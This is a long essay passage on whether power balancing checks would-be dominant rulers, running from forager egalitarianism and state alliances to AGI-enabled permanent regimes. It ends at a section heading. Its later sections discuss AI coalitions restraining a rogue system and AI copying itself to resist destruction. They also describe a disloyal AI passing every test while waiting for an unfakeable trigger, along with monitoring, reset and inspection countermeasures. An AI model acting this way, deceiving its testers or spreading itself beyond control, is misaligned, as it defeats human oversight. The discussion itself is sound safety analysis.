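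Such bargains work best when the parties want different things. If two groups both want to devote every galaxy to worship, but of different gods, neither has much to offer the other, though compromise might still spare them a war. Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals with different values can often expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. If a war between two equal rivals would destroy a fifth of the available resources, each could expect 40 per cent from fighting and 50 per cent from an even split.

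Bargaining also makes threats possible. Alice might threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob, who cares about them, gives her what she wants. Bob would then be worse off than if he had never met her, whether he gave in or not. Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure whether any legal system could reliably prevent such threats.

### One ruler or ten blocs

An example with invented numbers shows how these possibilities affect the choice between one ruler and many. Suppose a single ruler has a 30 per cent chance of having good values. If he has them, he would use all the world's resources well, and otherwise he would use none of them well. Alternatively, suppose ten blocs each control a tenth of the resources, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of having good values.

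The expected share of resources used well is 30 per cent with either one ruler or ten blocs. But the chance that none of them is used well is 70 per cent with one ruler and only about 3 per cent (0.7^10) with ten blocs, so someone who mainly wants to avoid a total loss should prefer ten blocs. The chance that all ten blocs have good values is about 1 in 170,000, so someone who thinks a future succeeds only if nearly everything goes right should prefer one ruler.

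Trade could strongly favour the blocs. Suppose whenever at least one bloc had good values, it could bargain with the others until 90 per cent of all resources were used well. The expected share of resources used well would rise to about 87 per cent (0.97 × 0.9). A single ruler would have nobody to trade with, so the expected share under him would stay at 30 per cent. If the blocs all wanted the same resources for incompatible purposes, trade would add little, and their expected share would also be close to 30 per cent.

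If each party could destroy everything, that would count against the blocs. The table uses an assumed chance of either zero or 5 per cent that a given party, whether a ruler or a bloc, destroys everything, regardless of its values.

| Arrangement | Chance that each party destroys everything | Expected share used well | Chance that nothing is used well |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 0% | 30% | 70% |
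| Ten blocs without trade | 0% | 30% | 3% |
| Ten blocs with trade | 0% | 87% | 3% |
| One ruler | 5% | 28.5% | 71.5% |
| Ten blocs without trade | 5% | 18% | 42% |
| Ten blocs with trade | 5% | 52% | 42% |

On these assumptions, ten blocs that traded well would have a higher expected share than one ruler as long as each party's chance of destroying everything was below about 11 per cent. If the blocs didn't trade, any such chance would make their expected share lower than the ruler's.

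Threats could be worse than destruction. Suppose the blocs didn't trade, and spent 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out threats, leaving 29.7 per cent used well. If harm mattered as much as good, the net result would be 28.7 per cent. But on some moral views harm matters much more, and if it mattered 100 times as much, the result would be about minus 70 per cent, far worse than an empty universe. A sadistic ruler could do as much harm without threatening anyone, so having a single ruler would not reliably prevent such harm either.

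The blocs' advantage also depends on their values being independent, because ten blocs that all shared the same mistake would be no safer than one ruler. Ten human blocs might disagree about religion and economics but all keep hens in cages, so dividing power among them would not help the hens. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people might design digital minds never to complain about their servitude. Such minds would be as unable as hens to seek a correction. The values-first view is most convincing in these cases, because a check can bring in better values only if somebody with power already holds them.

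### Knowing a ruler's values in advance

In the example, the ruler and the blocs were equally likely to have good values, but people don't gain supreme power at random. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, thinks that likely dictators are more prone than average to sadism, narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. Suppose 30 per cent of people would make good rulers, and the others are each four times as likely to seize power. Whoever seized power would then have about a 10 per cent chance of being a good ruler.

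Testing the candidates might not help much. Suppose a test passed 90 per cent of good candidates and 30 per cent of bad ones. Among people likely to seize power, someone who passed would still have only about a one-in-four chance of being good. Bad candidates would also have a strong incentive to learn how to pass. Even an accurate test would measure only present values, and Herd concedes it is hard to tell what anyone would want after centuries of absolute power.

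Defenders of the values-first view can fairly reply that nobody can certify the values of ten blocs either, and that the blocs' leaders might have risen just as ruthlessly. But if each bloc's chance of having good values also fell to 10 per cent, the chance that none of them had good values would be about 35 per cent (0.9^10), compared with 90 per cent for a single ruler.

Uncertainty about a future ruler's values is a reason to want checks, even if checks have no value of their own. Giving one candidate all the power might be sensible if we knew that candidate would rule perfectly, but nobody is in a position to know this. Safeguards against seizures of power could also improve the values of whoever ends up in charge, by keeping out some of the people most willing to break the rules to get there.

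## Whether the weaker combine against the strongest

Keeping ruthless people out of power usually takes several others acting together. Few people or states have been strong enough to defeat all the others at once, but that limits them only if the others join forces. A man who couldn't defeat three neighbours at once can still rule all three if each hopes the other two will deal with him. If the weaker parties reliably joined forces in time, this would be a self-correcting mechanism that needed no constitution.

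### How foragers deal with bullies

Some of the best evidence that the weaker combine against the strongest comes from very small groups. Many nomadic foragers have no chief who can give orders. Anthropologists had often attributed this to nomadic life, since people who move camp every few weeks can't accumulate much property. Christopher Boehm argued in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993) that foragers stay equal on purpose. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy because the ordinary members of the group jointly control anyone who tries to boss them about, instead of the strong controlling the weak.

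Boehm collected reports from 48 small-scale societies around the world and sorted the ways people restrained would-be bullies. They usually began with criticism and ridicule. If a leader remained overbearing, they ignored his orders, deposed him or moved away without him. In the worst cases they expelled or killed him.

The anthropologist Richard Lee experienced the mild end of this range among the !Kung of the Kalahari. He bought an enormous ox for a Christmas feast, and his hosts told him for days that it was a bag of bones. They later explained that they also insulted the kills of successful hunters, because a young man who brought home a lot of meat might begin to think of himself as a chief. Colin Turnbull described a more serious case among the Mbuti of the Congo forest. A hunter named Cephu secretly set his net in front of everyone else's, and when the others objected he said he was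 a chief. They laughed at him and told him to go and be a chief somewhere else. The few families in Cephu's group couldn't hunt well alone, so he apologised and gave up his meat.

Lee also recorded the execution of a !Kung man who had killed three people. The community ambushed him in daylight, and the men shot him with poisoned arrows. After he died, the women joined the men in stabbing his body with spears. Because everyone took part, his relatives had no single killer to blame.

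Hendrycks contrasts this behaviour with capuchin monkeys, whose strongest male eats first and mates with whichever females he chooses. He doesn't think selflessness explains why people resist bullies, and quotes the anthropologist Harold Schneider's remark that all men seek to rule, "but if they cannot rule they prefer to be equal". This makes the mechanism more credible, because it can work even among people who would each like to be the tyrant.

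Boehm's evidence has limits. He looked for reports of people restraining bullies, so his collection shows how they do it but not how often they fail. Executions are rare, and anthropologists have mostly heard about them years later. The foragers they studied often lived on land that farmers didn't want, under colonial governments that punished killing, and may not have been typical of foragers in the distant past.

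Not all foragers live as equals. On the Pacific coast of North America, people who could catch and store huge numbers of salmon had hereditary chiefs and kept slaves. Equality seems easier to defend where anyone can walk away and there are no stores to seize. Even then, groups that allowed no man to rule the other men often gave women less say. Everyone in a band of 30 people also knows who helped confront a bully and who stayed in camp, which is impossible in a country of 30 million. Over the last few thousand years, the habit of resisting bullies, however old it is, hasn't stopped most people from coming to live under rulers they couldn't expel.

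### Executions and thrown weapons

The primatologist Richard Wrangham gives execution a much larger role in human history. In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), he tries to explain why people lose their tempers far less often than chimpanzees but are very good at planned killing. He suggests that language let men plan together in secret and confirm that they would all take part, so they could kill a violent man by surprise at little risk to themselves. In his account, over perhaps 300,000 years they killed enough hot-tempered men to make humans calmer, as breeders did with dogs. His evidence is indirect. Humans share some features with domesticated animals, such as smaller faces than their ancestors had. But nobody can count the executions of the Stone Age, and other kinds of selection could have had similar effects.

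In Wrangham's account, once a group of men could safely kill the strongest man, they could kill anyone else too. He uses the philosopher Ernest Gellner's phrase "the tyranny of the cousins" for the power that such men held over women, younger men and people who broke with custom. A coalition that removes a dominant individual may take his place, and it will be harder to remove than he was.

The biologist Paul Bingham (1999), in *Human Uniqueness*, asked why joining such a coalition would be worth the danger. His answer begins with the human ability to throw stones and spears hard and accurately, which chimpanzees lack. Only a few attackers can get close enough to hit or bite one opponent, but ten people can throw things at him at once.

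Suppose a bully injures his attackers at a steady rate until he has taken a certain amount of damage, then stops fighting. Ten people throwing stones together will stop him in a tenth of the time one person would need, so he does a tenth of the harm, spread among ten people. Each faces a hundredth of the risk that a lone attacker would. If they had to fight him one at a time, he would do as much harm as he would to a lone attacker, and each would face a tenth of the risk on average. Weapons that work at a distance let many people attack at once, which makes joining in much less risky and reduces the temptation to leave the job to others.

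Whether the weaker combine against the strongest depends on who has the weapons. Anyone can pick up a stone, but armour, warhorses and castles were expensive, and a few people who owned them could control many who didn't. Hendrycks, following Boehm, gives the example of a slight person who defeats a much stronger attacker with a pistol, but a tyrant's guards can carry pistols too.

### The arithmetic of joining forces

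The English engineer Frederick Lanchester put the advantage of numbers into equations in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). He considered two forces in which every unit can fire at any unit on the other side. Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of units, and *a* and *b* their effectiveness, meaning how quickly each unit destroys enemy units. Each side then loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are firing at it:

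d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Dividing one equation by the other shows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays the same throughout the battle, so the side with the larger product of effectiveness and squared numbers wins. Numbers are squared because a larger force does more damage and also divides the enemy's fire among more targets.

Suppose one power and its three neighbours have 100 units each, but the power's units are four times as effective. Its strength is 4 × 100², or 40,000. The neighbours fighting together have a strength of 300², or 90,000. They win and keep about 224 of their 300 units, because 90,000 − 40,000 is 50,000, whose square root is about 224. But each neighbour alone has a strength of 10,000. If the strong power fights them one after another, its strength falls to 30,000, then 20,000, then 10,000. It destroys all three and still has 50 units, since 4 × 50² is 10,000.

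An alliance of only two neighbours would have a strength of 200², or 40,000, equal to the strong power's. The two sides would nearly destroy each other, leaving the third neighbour with the strongest army. Each neighbour would therefore like to be the one that stays out, but if all three wait, the strong power can defeat them one at a time. With a fourth neighbour of the same size, any three could win without the other, so the temptation to stay out would be greater.

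The advantage of numbers largely disappears when units can only fight one against one, as soldiers might in a narrow pass. Strength is then effectiveness times numbers, without the square. The strong power would have a strength of 400 against the united neighbours' 300, and would win with 25 units left. This supports Bingham's argument about weapons that work at a distance. But an alliance can fail even when the square law applies. If the strong power's units were more than nine times as effective as its neighbours', it would defeat all three even if they united, and so would be dominant in the strict sense.

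These equations fit some real battles better than others, since soldiers hide, retreat and run out of ammunition. Joseph Engel found in 1954 that they matched American losses on Iwo Jima quite well, but later analysts of the Ardennes and Kursk did not find a clear square law. The example is still useful for thinking about alliances because it shows how the same three neighbours can win easily or lose everything depending on when they act.

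### Whether power among states tends to balance

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that states usually act in time. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that states have no world police to protect them, so each must look after itself. When one state grows threateningly strong, others build up their own forces or make alliances. They do this out of fear, and it produces an even distribution of power even if none of them wants one. Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) quotes Waltz's view that the excessive accumulation of power by one state or coalition "elicits the opposition of others".

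Waltz wrote that hegemony had led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate", in a passage quoted in *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007). A hegemon is a state or coalition more powerful than any rival or likely alliance of rivals. If Waltz was right, states have had a working check on dominance for as long as they have existed.

Most of the evidence for his claim came from Europe over the last five centuries, as did the theory itself. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) therefore studied ancient and non-European systems. Their article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, and its companion book use eight case studies, two of them about Rome.

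| System | Leading power | What its rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, 900–600 BCE | Assyria | A coalition held it off in 853 BCE, but some later kings paid it for help against their neighbours |
| Greece and Persia, fifth century BCE | Persia in western Asia, but not in mainland Greece | About 30 Greek cities fought together, while many others submitted or stayed neutral |
| Mediterranean, around 200 BCE | Rome | Greek states asked Rome for help against nearer kings |
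| India, about 600–232 BCE | Magadha, later under the Maurya dynasty | A confederacy of republics resisted until its members quarrelled |
| China before 221 BCE | Qin | Alliances formed several times and broke up |
| Mexico and Peru before the Spanish conquest | The Aztec and Inca empires | Tlaxcala held out against the Aztecs and later joined the Spaniards |
| East Asia, 1300–1900 | China | Korea and Vietnam mostly accepted Chinese seniority |

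The researchers counted a system as hierarchic if one state dominated most of it politically and militarily. They defined hegemony as effective control over another state's foreign policy, so a state could be hegemon over a larger or smaller part of a system. They counted a state as balancing only if it was trying to check the power most likely to dominate everyone. If it helped that power against a local rival, they called this bandwagoning, even if the choice seemed sensible at the time.

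Kaufman and colleagues report that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance", the opposite of what Waltz's theory predicts. They also asked whether states had tried to balance but been overwhelmed, in which case part of the theory would still hold. Wohlforth and colleagues concluded that the evidence contradicts any theory that international systems generally tend towards balance.

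Their standard for hierarchy is lower than strict dominance. The Roman Empire meets it, although Parthia, its neighbour to the east, destroyed a large Roman army in 53 BCE and stayed independent. China meets it in East Asia, although Korea and Vietnam largely ran their own affairs. A finer scale, such as the one the political scientist David Wilkinson uses in *The Power Configuration Sequence*, would separate such cases. He distinguishes a system with one great power from one in which that power controls the others, and both from a single universal empire. A stricter standard would reduce the number of failures but would not remove the worst of them, because Qin conquered all its major rivals.

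### Why the alliances failed

Qin's victory resembles the strong power's victory in Lanchester's example. Seven large states were competing in China by the fourth century BCE. The others formed several alliances against Qin. One forced it to return land in 296 BCE, and another defeated its army in 247. But the allies distrusted one another and quarreled over territory. Qin made separate offers to some of them and bribed their ministers. Between 230 and 221 BCE, it conquered the other six states one after another. The last, Qi, had stayed neutral while the others fell.

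Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* compares ancient China with early modern Europe and argues against treating Europe as normal and China as an exception. Theories of balance cover the forces that check an expanding state but tend to leave out what that state can do about them. An ambitious ruler knows that other states may combine, and can divide them first.

Some states also saw more to gain from helping the strongest power than from resisting it. Schweller calls joining the stronger side to share in its gains "bandwagoning for profit." King Ahaz of Judah had a more defensible reason, since Damascus and Israel attacked him in the 730s BCE, but by paying Assyria to help him he also left it with fewer rivals. Assyria destroyed Damascus and then Israel, and Judah became its subject.

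It can be hard to tell who the greatest danger is. Around 200 BCE, the kings of Macedon and of the Seleucid empire seemed to threaten the smaller states of the eastern Mediterranean, so Rhodes and Pergamum asked Rome for help. Rome was stronger but further away, and it defeated both kings within about a dozen years. The smaller states had successfully balanced against their nearest threats, which helped Rome dominate them. Kaufman and colleagues note that several powers may be trying to dominate at the same time, so resistance to one can help another succeed.

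A threatened state can try to balance alone by copying what makes its rival strong. In the fourth century BCE, the minister Shang Yang reorganised Qin so that it could conscript and tax its people far more thoroughly, and he awarded rank for success in battle. Such reforms take power from nobles and officials, who have good reason to resist them. Shang Yang's enemies killed him after his royal patron died, although Qin kept many of his reforms. Kaufman and colleagues argue that such resistance makes imitation slower than Waltz's theory requires. Meanwhile, a state that learns to govern conquered land well can use what it gains from each victory to fight the next war. If the strong power in Lanchester's example could recruit back to 100 units after every battle, it would finish its third war with about 87 units instead of 50.

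Some things did help the weaker side. Kaufman and colleagues point out that an expanding empire meets new peoples, who may organise states of their own to resist it. People attached to a local identity may also rebel more often after a conquest. Neither kind of resistance is dependable. Newcomers can't help where there are no outside peoples to draw in, as Japan's experience suggests. Independent warlords fought one another there for about a century after 1467, and none dominated. Oda Nobunaga and Toyotomi Hideyoshi then united the country between 1568 and 1590, and no foreign power intervened to stop them.

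Most of these empires eventually fell, sometimes to an alliance. The Babylonians and the Medes destroyed Assyria's capital in 612 BCE, after civil wars had weakened Assyria. Within about 75 years Persia ruled most of the region, and its empire was larger than Assyria's had been. Qin's dynasty collapsed in 206 BCE, 15 years after it had united China, but the Han dynasty soon reunited most of the country. Most of the peoples these empires had conquered came under new rulers instead of becoming independent.

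*The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon, 2009) reviewed four books on the subject and found strong reasons not to treat balance as the normal condition of international politics. Writing about the review in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), Nexon allowed that a weak version of the theory might survive, in which fear pushes states to arm and seek allies but nothing ensures that they succeed. This version fits the cases well, but it falls far short of a self-correcting mechanism, because Qin's neighbours were no better off for having tried.

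### Why Europe stayed divided

By contrast, Lebow and Valentino (2009) found in *Lost in transition* that hegemony has almost never characterised the European system or the wider international system that followed it. No state could order the system to suit itself at the expense of the other major powers for any extended period. They were criticising a different theory, that wars break out when a rising state overtakes a dominant one, but their finding is also what Waltz would expect.

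Part of the difference from the ancient cases comes from definitions, since Lebow and Valentino require more than domination over most of a system. But Europe was still unusual, since no European state after Rome has conquered all its rivals as Qin did.

Alliances helped prevent any one state from ruling Europe. Coalitions fought Louis XIV and later Napoleon, who came closer than anyone else to ruling the continent. But the first five coalitions against revolutionary and Napoleonic France failed. In 1805 Prussia stayed out while Napoleon defeated Austria and Russia, and the next year he defeated Prussia. The major powers all fought him together only after he had lost most of an army in Russia in 1812, and they took Paris in 1814. The weaker states did eventually combine, but it took more than 20 years and depended heavily on Napoleon's own mistakes.

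In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel estimates that Rome ruled about four-fifths of Europe's people at its height. No later state came close to that share for long, whereas China was repeatedly reunified after breaking apart. Scheidel traces the difference partly to the centuries after the western empire fell, when Europe's new kings gave their followers land instead of salaries and gradually lost the ability to tax. Nobles, bishops and towns became powerful enough to obstruct them, so any king who wanted to conquer Europe had trouble raising a large enough army.

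Scheidel thinks geography mattered too. Mountains and seas divide Europe into regions that are hard to rule from one place, while northern China has a large open plain. China also lies beside the Eurasian steppe, and he argues that the constant threat from its mounted warriors encouraged large, militarised states in the north, which could then conquer the south. Most of western Europe was too far from the steppe for this to happen.

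If Scheidel is right, alliances could prevent conquest fairly easily in Europe because weak kings and difficult terrain had already made it hard. Kaufman and colleagues found no consistent effect of geography across their own cases, and noted that the mountains of Iran didn't stop the Medes from uniting it. So terrain alone can't explain why Europe stayed divided. Scheidel's combination of causes is more convincing, but it occurred once, which gives little reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

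The division also protected only Europeans. While European states checked one another at home, several of them conquered much of Asia, Africa and the Americas, and together they dominated most of the world. Their rivalry encouraged each empire to seize land before another could. It also sometimes gave other peoples a useful ally, but other animals can't seek such allies.

### The missing alliance against the United States

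After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, no single rival could match the United States. Robert Jervis, introducing H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 10-29* (2019), recalled that many scholars expected other states to balance against the United States, especially after it invaded Iraq in 2003. Many observers also expected China's neighbours to combine against China as it grew. Neither prediction came true, and scholars began to wonder what was wrong with the theory.

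The United States may already have been too strong for other states to combine against. Stuenkel (2015), in *Book review*, describes Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth's argument that once power is concentrated beyond a certain threshold, the usual constraints on the leading state's security policy stop working. Other states gain little by forming an alliance that would lose anyway. The leading state would then resemble the strong power in Lanchester's example after its advantage passes nine to one. If so, balancing works worst when one power is closest to dominance.

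Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, argue that there was nothing to explain, because the theory applies mainly to land powers, such as those of continental Europe, whose armies threaten their neighbours' territory. Leading sea powers care more about trade and markets, so other states have less reason to fear conquest by them. They found that over five centuries, states often combined against the strongest land power in Europe but much less often against the strongest sea power in the world.

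Stephen Walt's "balance of threat" theory gives more weight to intentions. In the summary given by a Taipei Times column (2026), states tend to form alliances against countries that are both mighty and hostile. This helps explain why most rich countries sided with the United States against the Soviet Union in the Cold War, although the United States was stronger. It also implies that American threats could provoke an alliance against the United States, which its strength had not done. Walt wrote in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (2026) that nobody should be surprised at how the world was reacting to Donald Trump's threats. The Taipei Times columnist suggested that both friends and foes of the United States might make new trade pacts or even military alliances.

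If such alliances last, they will be evidence that weaker states still respond when the strongest one alarms them. But trade pacts are far easier to make than a joint army. Walt's theory also implies that a power that behaved mildly might face little resistance until it was too strong to resist, and it could then change its behaviour or its government.

### AI systems that restrain one another

Hendrycks, who expects selection to favour selfish AI systems, hopes to use Boehm's mechanism against them. He proposes an "AI Leviathan", named after the sovereign in Thomas Hobbes's political theory, in which many AI systems with different goals would cooperate, with help from people, to stop any one system from seizing power. He thinks that rules and incentives might prevent some systems from becoming dangerous, but that a coalition offers the best protection against one that already is. He also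 wants developers to build the technical means of cooperation early, unlike the internet's designers, who gave little thought to security and left problems that decades of repairs have not fully fixed.

Hendrycks says the proposal works only as long as no single agent is stronger than the rest combined, a limit it shares with any alliance. He warns that power and wealth are often distributed very unequally, citing eight billionaires who own as much as the poorest half of the world's people.

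Whether the weaker agents can together outweigh the strongest depends more on how unequally power is distributed than on how many agents there are. Suppose the second-strongest AI system has half the power of the strongest, the third has a third, and so on. The second, third and fourth systems together would slightly outweigh the strongest, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 is about 1.08. Now suppose the second has a quarter of the strongest system's power, the third a ninth, the fourth a sixteenth, and so on. All the others together would never have more than about 65 per cent of the strongest system's power, however many there were.

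Weapons might not equalize power as they did among foragers. A spear can kill the strongest man in a band, but Hendrycks thinks it may be hard to find ways to destroy AI systems with few vulnerabilities. Destroying one computer would not destroy a system that had copied itself onto many others.

AI systems able to combine against a rogue system could also combine against people, just as Wrangham's executioners could turn on anyone in the band. Hendrycks admits that this would be catastrophic, though he thinks a group of systems with differing goals would plausibly be less risky than one very powerful system. That seems right if their goals differ on how to treat humans, but other differences would not protect people from systems that all saw them as an obstacle.

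He therefore wants the coalition to depend on humans, and compares this to the partnership between corals and the algae inside them. The coral gives the algae shelter and some of the chemicals they need, and receives up to 90 per cent of the organic material the algae make. But he says people may have little to offer advanced AI systems, and competition would favour systems that worked without people. The foragers Boehm described could each throw a spear or walk away from the camp. People would need some comparable power over the AI systems in the coalition, or they would remain members only as long as the other members wanted them.

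## Whether advanced technology would remove the limits on past rulers

The foragers Boehm described could restrain a bully because he needed their help and couldn't fight them all. Later rulers commanded far more force, but they grew old, and they still needed soldiers, officials and heirs, any of whom might turn against them or want something different. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that AGI could free a ruler from nearly all of these weaknesses. If that is right, the fall of past tyrannies is a poor guide to how long a future one would last.

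### Four things that ended past regimes

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman group the causes of past instability into foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological or social change, and internal rebellion. They don't claim the list is complete, and several causes often worked together.

Foreign intervention ended Pol Pot's rule in Cambodia. His Khmer Rouge movement took power in 1975, abolished religion and purged its own members, and well over a million people died under it. Few Cambodians could resist. The Vietnamese army invaded at the end of 1978 and captured the capital in about two weeks. A world government would have no neighbour that could invade it. No world government has existed, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that one has been technologically possible only for a short time, so its absence is weak evidence about the future.

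Francisco Franco ruled Spain from 1939 until he died in November 1975. He had chosen Juan Carlos, a grandson of the last king, as his successor and had supervised his education, but by June 1977 Spain had held free elections with Juan Carlos's support. AGI might spare a future dictator the need for a successor by speeding up medical research until people no longer aged. A regime could also hand power to AI systems, which don't age, and keep copies of them in so many places that no accident or assassin could destroy them all.

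New technology can help spread ideas that a regime would once have suppressed. In 1209 Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. According to MacAskill, it killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. When Martin Luther challenged the Church in 1517, his supporters had printing presses. The economist Jared Rubin found in 2014 that cities with a press by 1500 were considerably more likely to become Protestant. Disruption of this kind would stop at technological maturity, when nothing important was left to invent. It might stop sooner if one party already controlled as many loyal AI systems as it wanted, because hardly any invention could help a powerless group enough to overtake that party.

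Many rebellions succeed because the ruler's own supporters join them. In Romania in December 1989, soldiers at first fired on people protesting against Nicolae Ceaușescu. Then the army changed sides, and a firing squad shot him on Christmas Day. Robot soldiers that fully shared the regime's goals would not have changed sides. Rebels who are strong enough can also defeat an army that stays loyal, but a regime with enough AI systems could watch everyone who might rebel.

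Constant surveillance of everybody would be extremely expensive at present. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight leading AI chips, which together probably did at least as much computation as a human brain. At that price, using eight chips to run an AI watcher for each of eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, over six times world output. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After a hundredfold fall, the surveillance would cost about $7 trillion a year, or roughly 6 per cent of current world output. These estimates assume that AGI would need no more computation than a brain, which nobody knows. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution could manage with much less surveillance, as long as it kept others from building powerful weapons or escaping to parts of space it didn't control.

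### What changes when a dictator dies

Death has so far limited how long any one person can rule, but a regime often outlives its ruler. The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz looked at 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92 per cent of cases. The officials and generals around a dictator usually have a lot to lose from a change of system, so they have good reason to agree on a successor.

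Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, used data on political leaders to estimate that dictators who didn't age would rule about four years longer on average than the 12 or so years they manage now. A new dictator has many enemies and a high risk of losing power. The risk drops as he gets rid of those enemies, then slowly rises again, partly because of age. But ambitious colleagues bring down far more dictators than old age does, and they would still want the job if nobody aged.

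An average can conceal a few very long reigns. An unageing dictator with an average reign of 16 years and the same risk of losing power every year would have only about a one-in-500 chance of lasting a century. But some dictators are much more secure than others. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed both men, Caplan thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that an unageing Stalin would still be ruling Russia, and Sandberg disagrees. Caplan's figure implies that Stalin's risk of losing power after 1953 would have been only about a third of 1 per cent a year, compared with about 6 per cent for the dictator in the example. This isn't absurd for someone who had already killed most of his plausible rivals. One ruler that secure in charge of the whole world would matter more than how long dictators last on average.

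Individual rulers also matter more than the survival of their regimes suggests. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of these deaths was close to random, so any consistent change in economic growth afterwards was probably due to the change of leader. They found such changes in autocracies but not in democracies. In a later study, they compared successful and failed assassination attempts on leaders. Autocracies were about 13 percentage points more likely to become democracies after a successful attempt than after a failed one, but most still stayed autocratic.

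A regime can survive and still change its aims, as the Soviet one did after Stalin died. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. MacAskill cares more about whether values persist than whether a particular ruler or regime does. By that standard, death has been a stronger limit than the 92 per cent figure suggests.

Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He argues that democratic institutions keep replacing leaders at a steady rate, but they don't replace voters. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may require new generations with different views, as the physicist Max Planck thought scientific progress did. If so, a democracy of unageing citizens could keep changing its government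 while its moral views stayed the same. This would be especially bad for farm animals, which can do little to change the minds of people already alive.

Parents could have a similar effect even if they did die. With enough control over biology, they could choose their children's moral views, and designers of digital minds could choose the views of those minds. Each generation might then pass on its prejudices perfectly, even without a dictator.

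### How long empires have lasted

Records of whole empires test all four limits together. In 2011 the mathematician Samuel Arbesman found that 41 ancient empires lasted about 220 years on average, and that an old empire was about as likely to collapse as a young one, similar to the pattern Van Valen found among fossils. At that rate of collapse, an empire has about a 1 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000. For an empire to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk of collapse would need to be about 6,500 times lower.

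Marten Scheffer and colleagues reached a slightly different result in 2023. Using data on hundreds of premodern states, they found that the risk of collapse rose for about the first two centuries and then levelled off. It is often hard to say when a state began or ended, which may explain some of the difference. Neither study found that states generally became safer with age, as a regime would have to do to become permanent.

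Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that extract wealth for a few people could make states more fragile. AGI wouldn't necessarily fix all of these, and a government run by millions of AI systems might be more complex than any before it. But inequality is dangerous to a state largely because its rulers need other people to work and fight, so a regime with machines to do both could be extremely unequal and still be secure.

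### Preserving a ruler's values

The technical case for permanent rule begins with record-keeping. The people who wrote the Bible have influenced later generations far more than people who lived before writing, but nobody can ask them about nuclear weapons. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be a detailed digital copy of someone's brain, or an AI system that had spent years discussing difficult cases with an institution's founders. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the American constitution.

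Computers can keep such a record almost perfectly, because they store information as separate digits and can correct a damaged copy by comparing it with others. Suppose each of three copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting a particular digit wrong. A majority vote fails only if at least two are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent. With five copies, the chance falls to about 0.001 per cent, and each further pair reduces it roughly another thirtyfold.

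Calculations can use the same method. The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the 1950s that a computer made of unreliable parts can still give reliable answers if it repeats each step and takes the most common result. A calculation with *w* steps then requires work proportional to *w* log *w*, so going from a million steps to a trillion would only double the repetition needed for each step.

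All this assumes that the errors are independent. If there were a 0.1 per cent chance that a single event would corrupt every copy in the same way, adding copies could not bring the chance of failure below 0.1 per cent. Keeping copies on different continents prevents one fire or earthquake from destroying them all, but it wouldn't help if they shared a design flaw or if the same bad argument could corrupt them all.

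Ord puts the risk that a natural disaster will destroy humanity or permanently end civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If the risk stayed the same each century, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years. An AI civilisation should do better. Asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole planet mainly because their dust could block the sun for several years, and computers could run on nuclear power until it cleared.

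### Keeping a learning system loyal

A perfect record is useful to a regime only if the systems in charge keep following it. Those systems would have to learn about a changing world, and learning might cause value drift, an unintended change in their goals. Human values are tied to beliefs, habits and intuitions, so a new experience can alter them, and the same may be true of AGI.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could wake an original copy of its founding mind whenever it faced an important decision. The copy would not have had time to drift, but it would know nothing about recent history, so a slanted briefing could mislead it. To reduce this risk, the institution could wake several copies, present the facts to each in a different order and let them argue before they voted. It could also frequently reset AI systems that did routine work. Less experienced copies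 could supervise the systems that needed long experience, with the power to stop anything catastrophic.

A disloyal system might behave well in every test and wait for a signal that its supervisors couldn't fake, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. Supervisors could watch the system closely whenever it received an input they couldn't have produced, or examine its internal workings for signs of disloyalty. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that a determined institution could eventually build AGI that it could inspect this thoroughly.

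Preventing drift in values can also prevent moral progress. Suppose the experienced copies came to believe that the founders had been wrong about animals, while the original copies rejected the argument. An institution that feared drift would treat the new belief as a fault, reset the copies that held it and keep others from hearing the argument. It might ban philosophy altogether, which could allow values that made no sense on reflection to last indefinitely.

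Copied humans might be less reliable than designed AI systems. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, police and army with copies of himself. But as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out, people's desires are partly about themselves. Each copy might therefore want to be the one in charge, and the original Stalin would probably not feel safe among them. An institution that used conscious AI systems might avoid this problem but still treat them terribly by repeatedly testing and resetting them.

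### What the argument assumes

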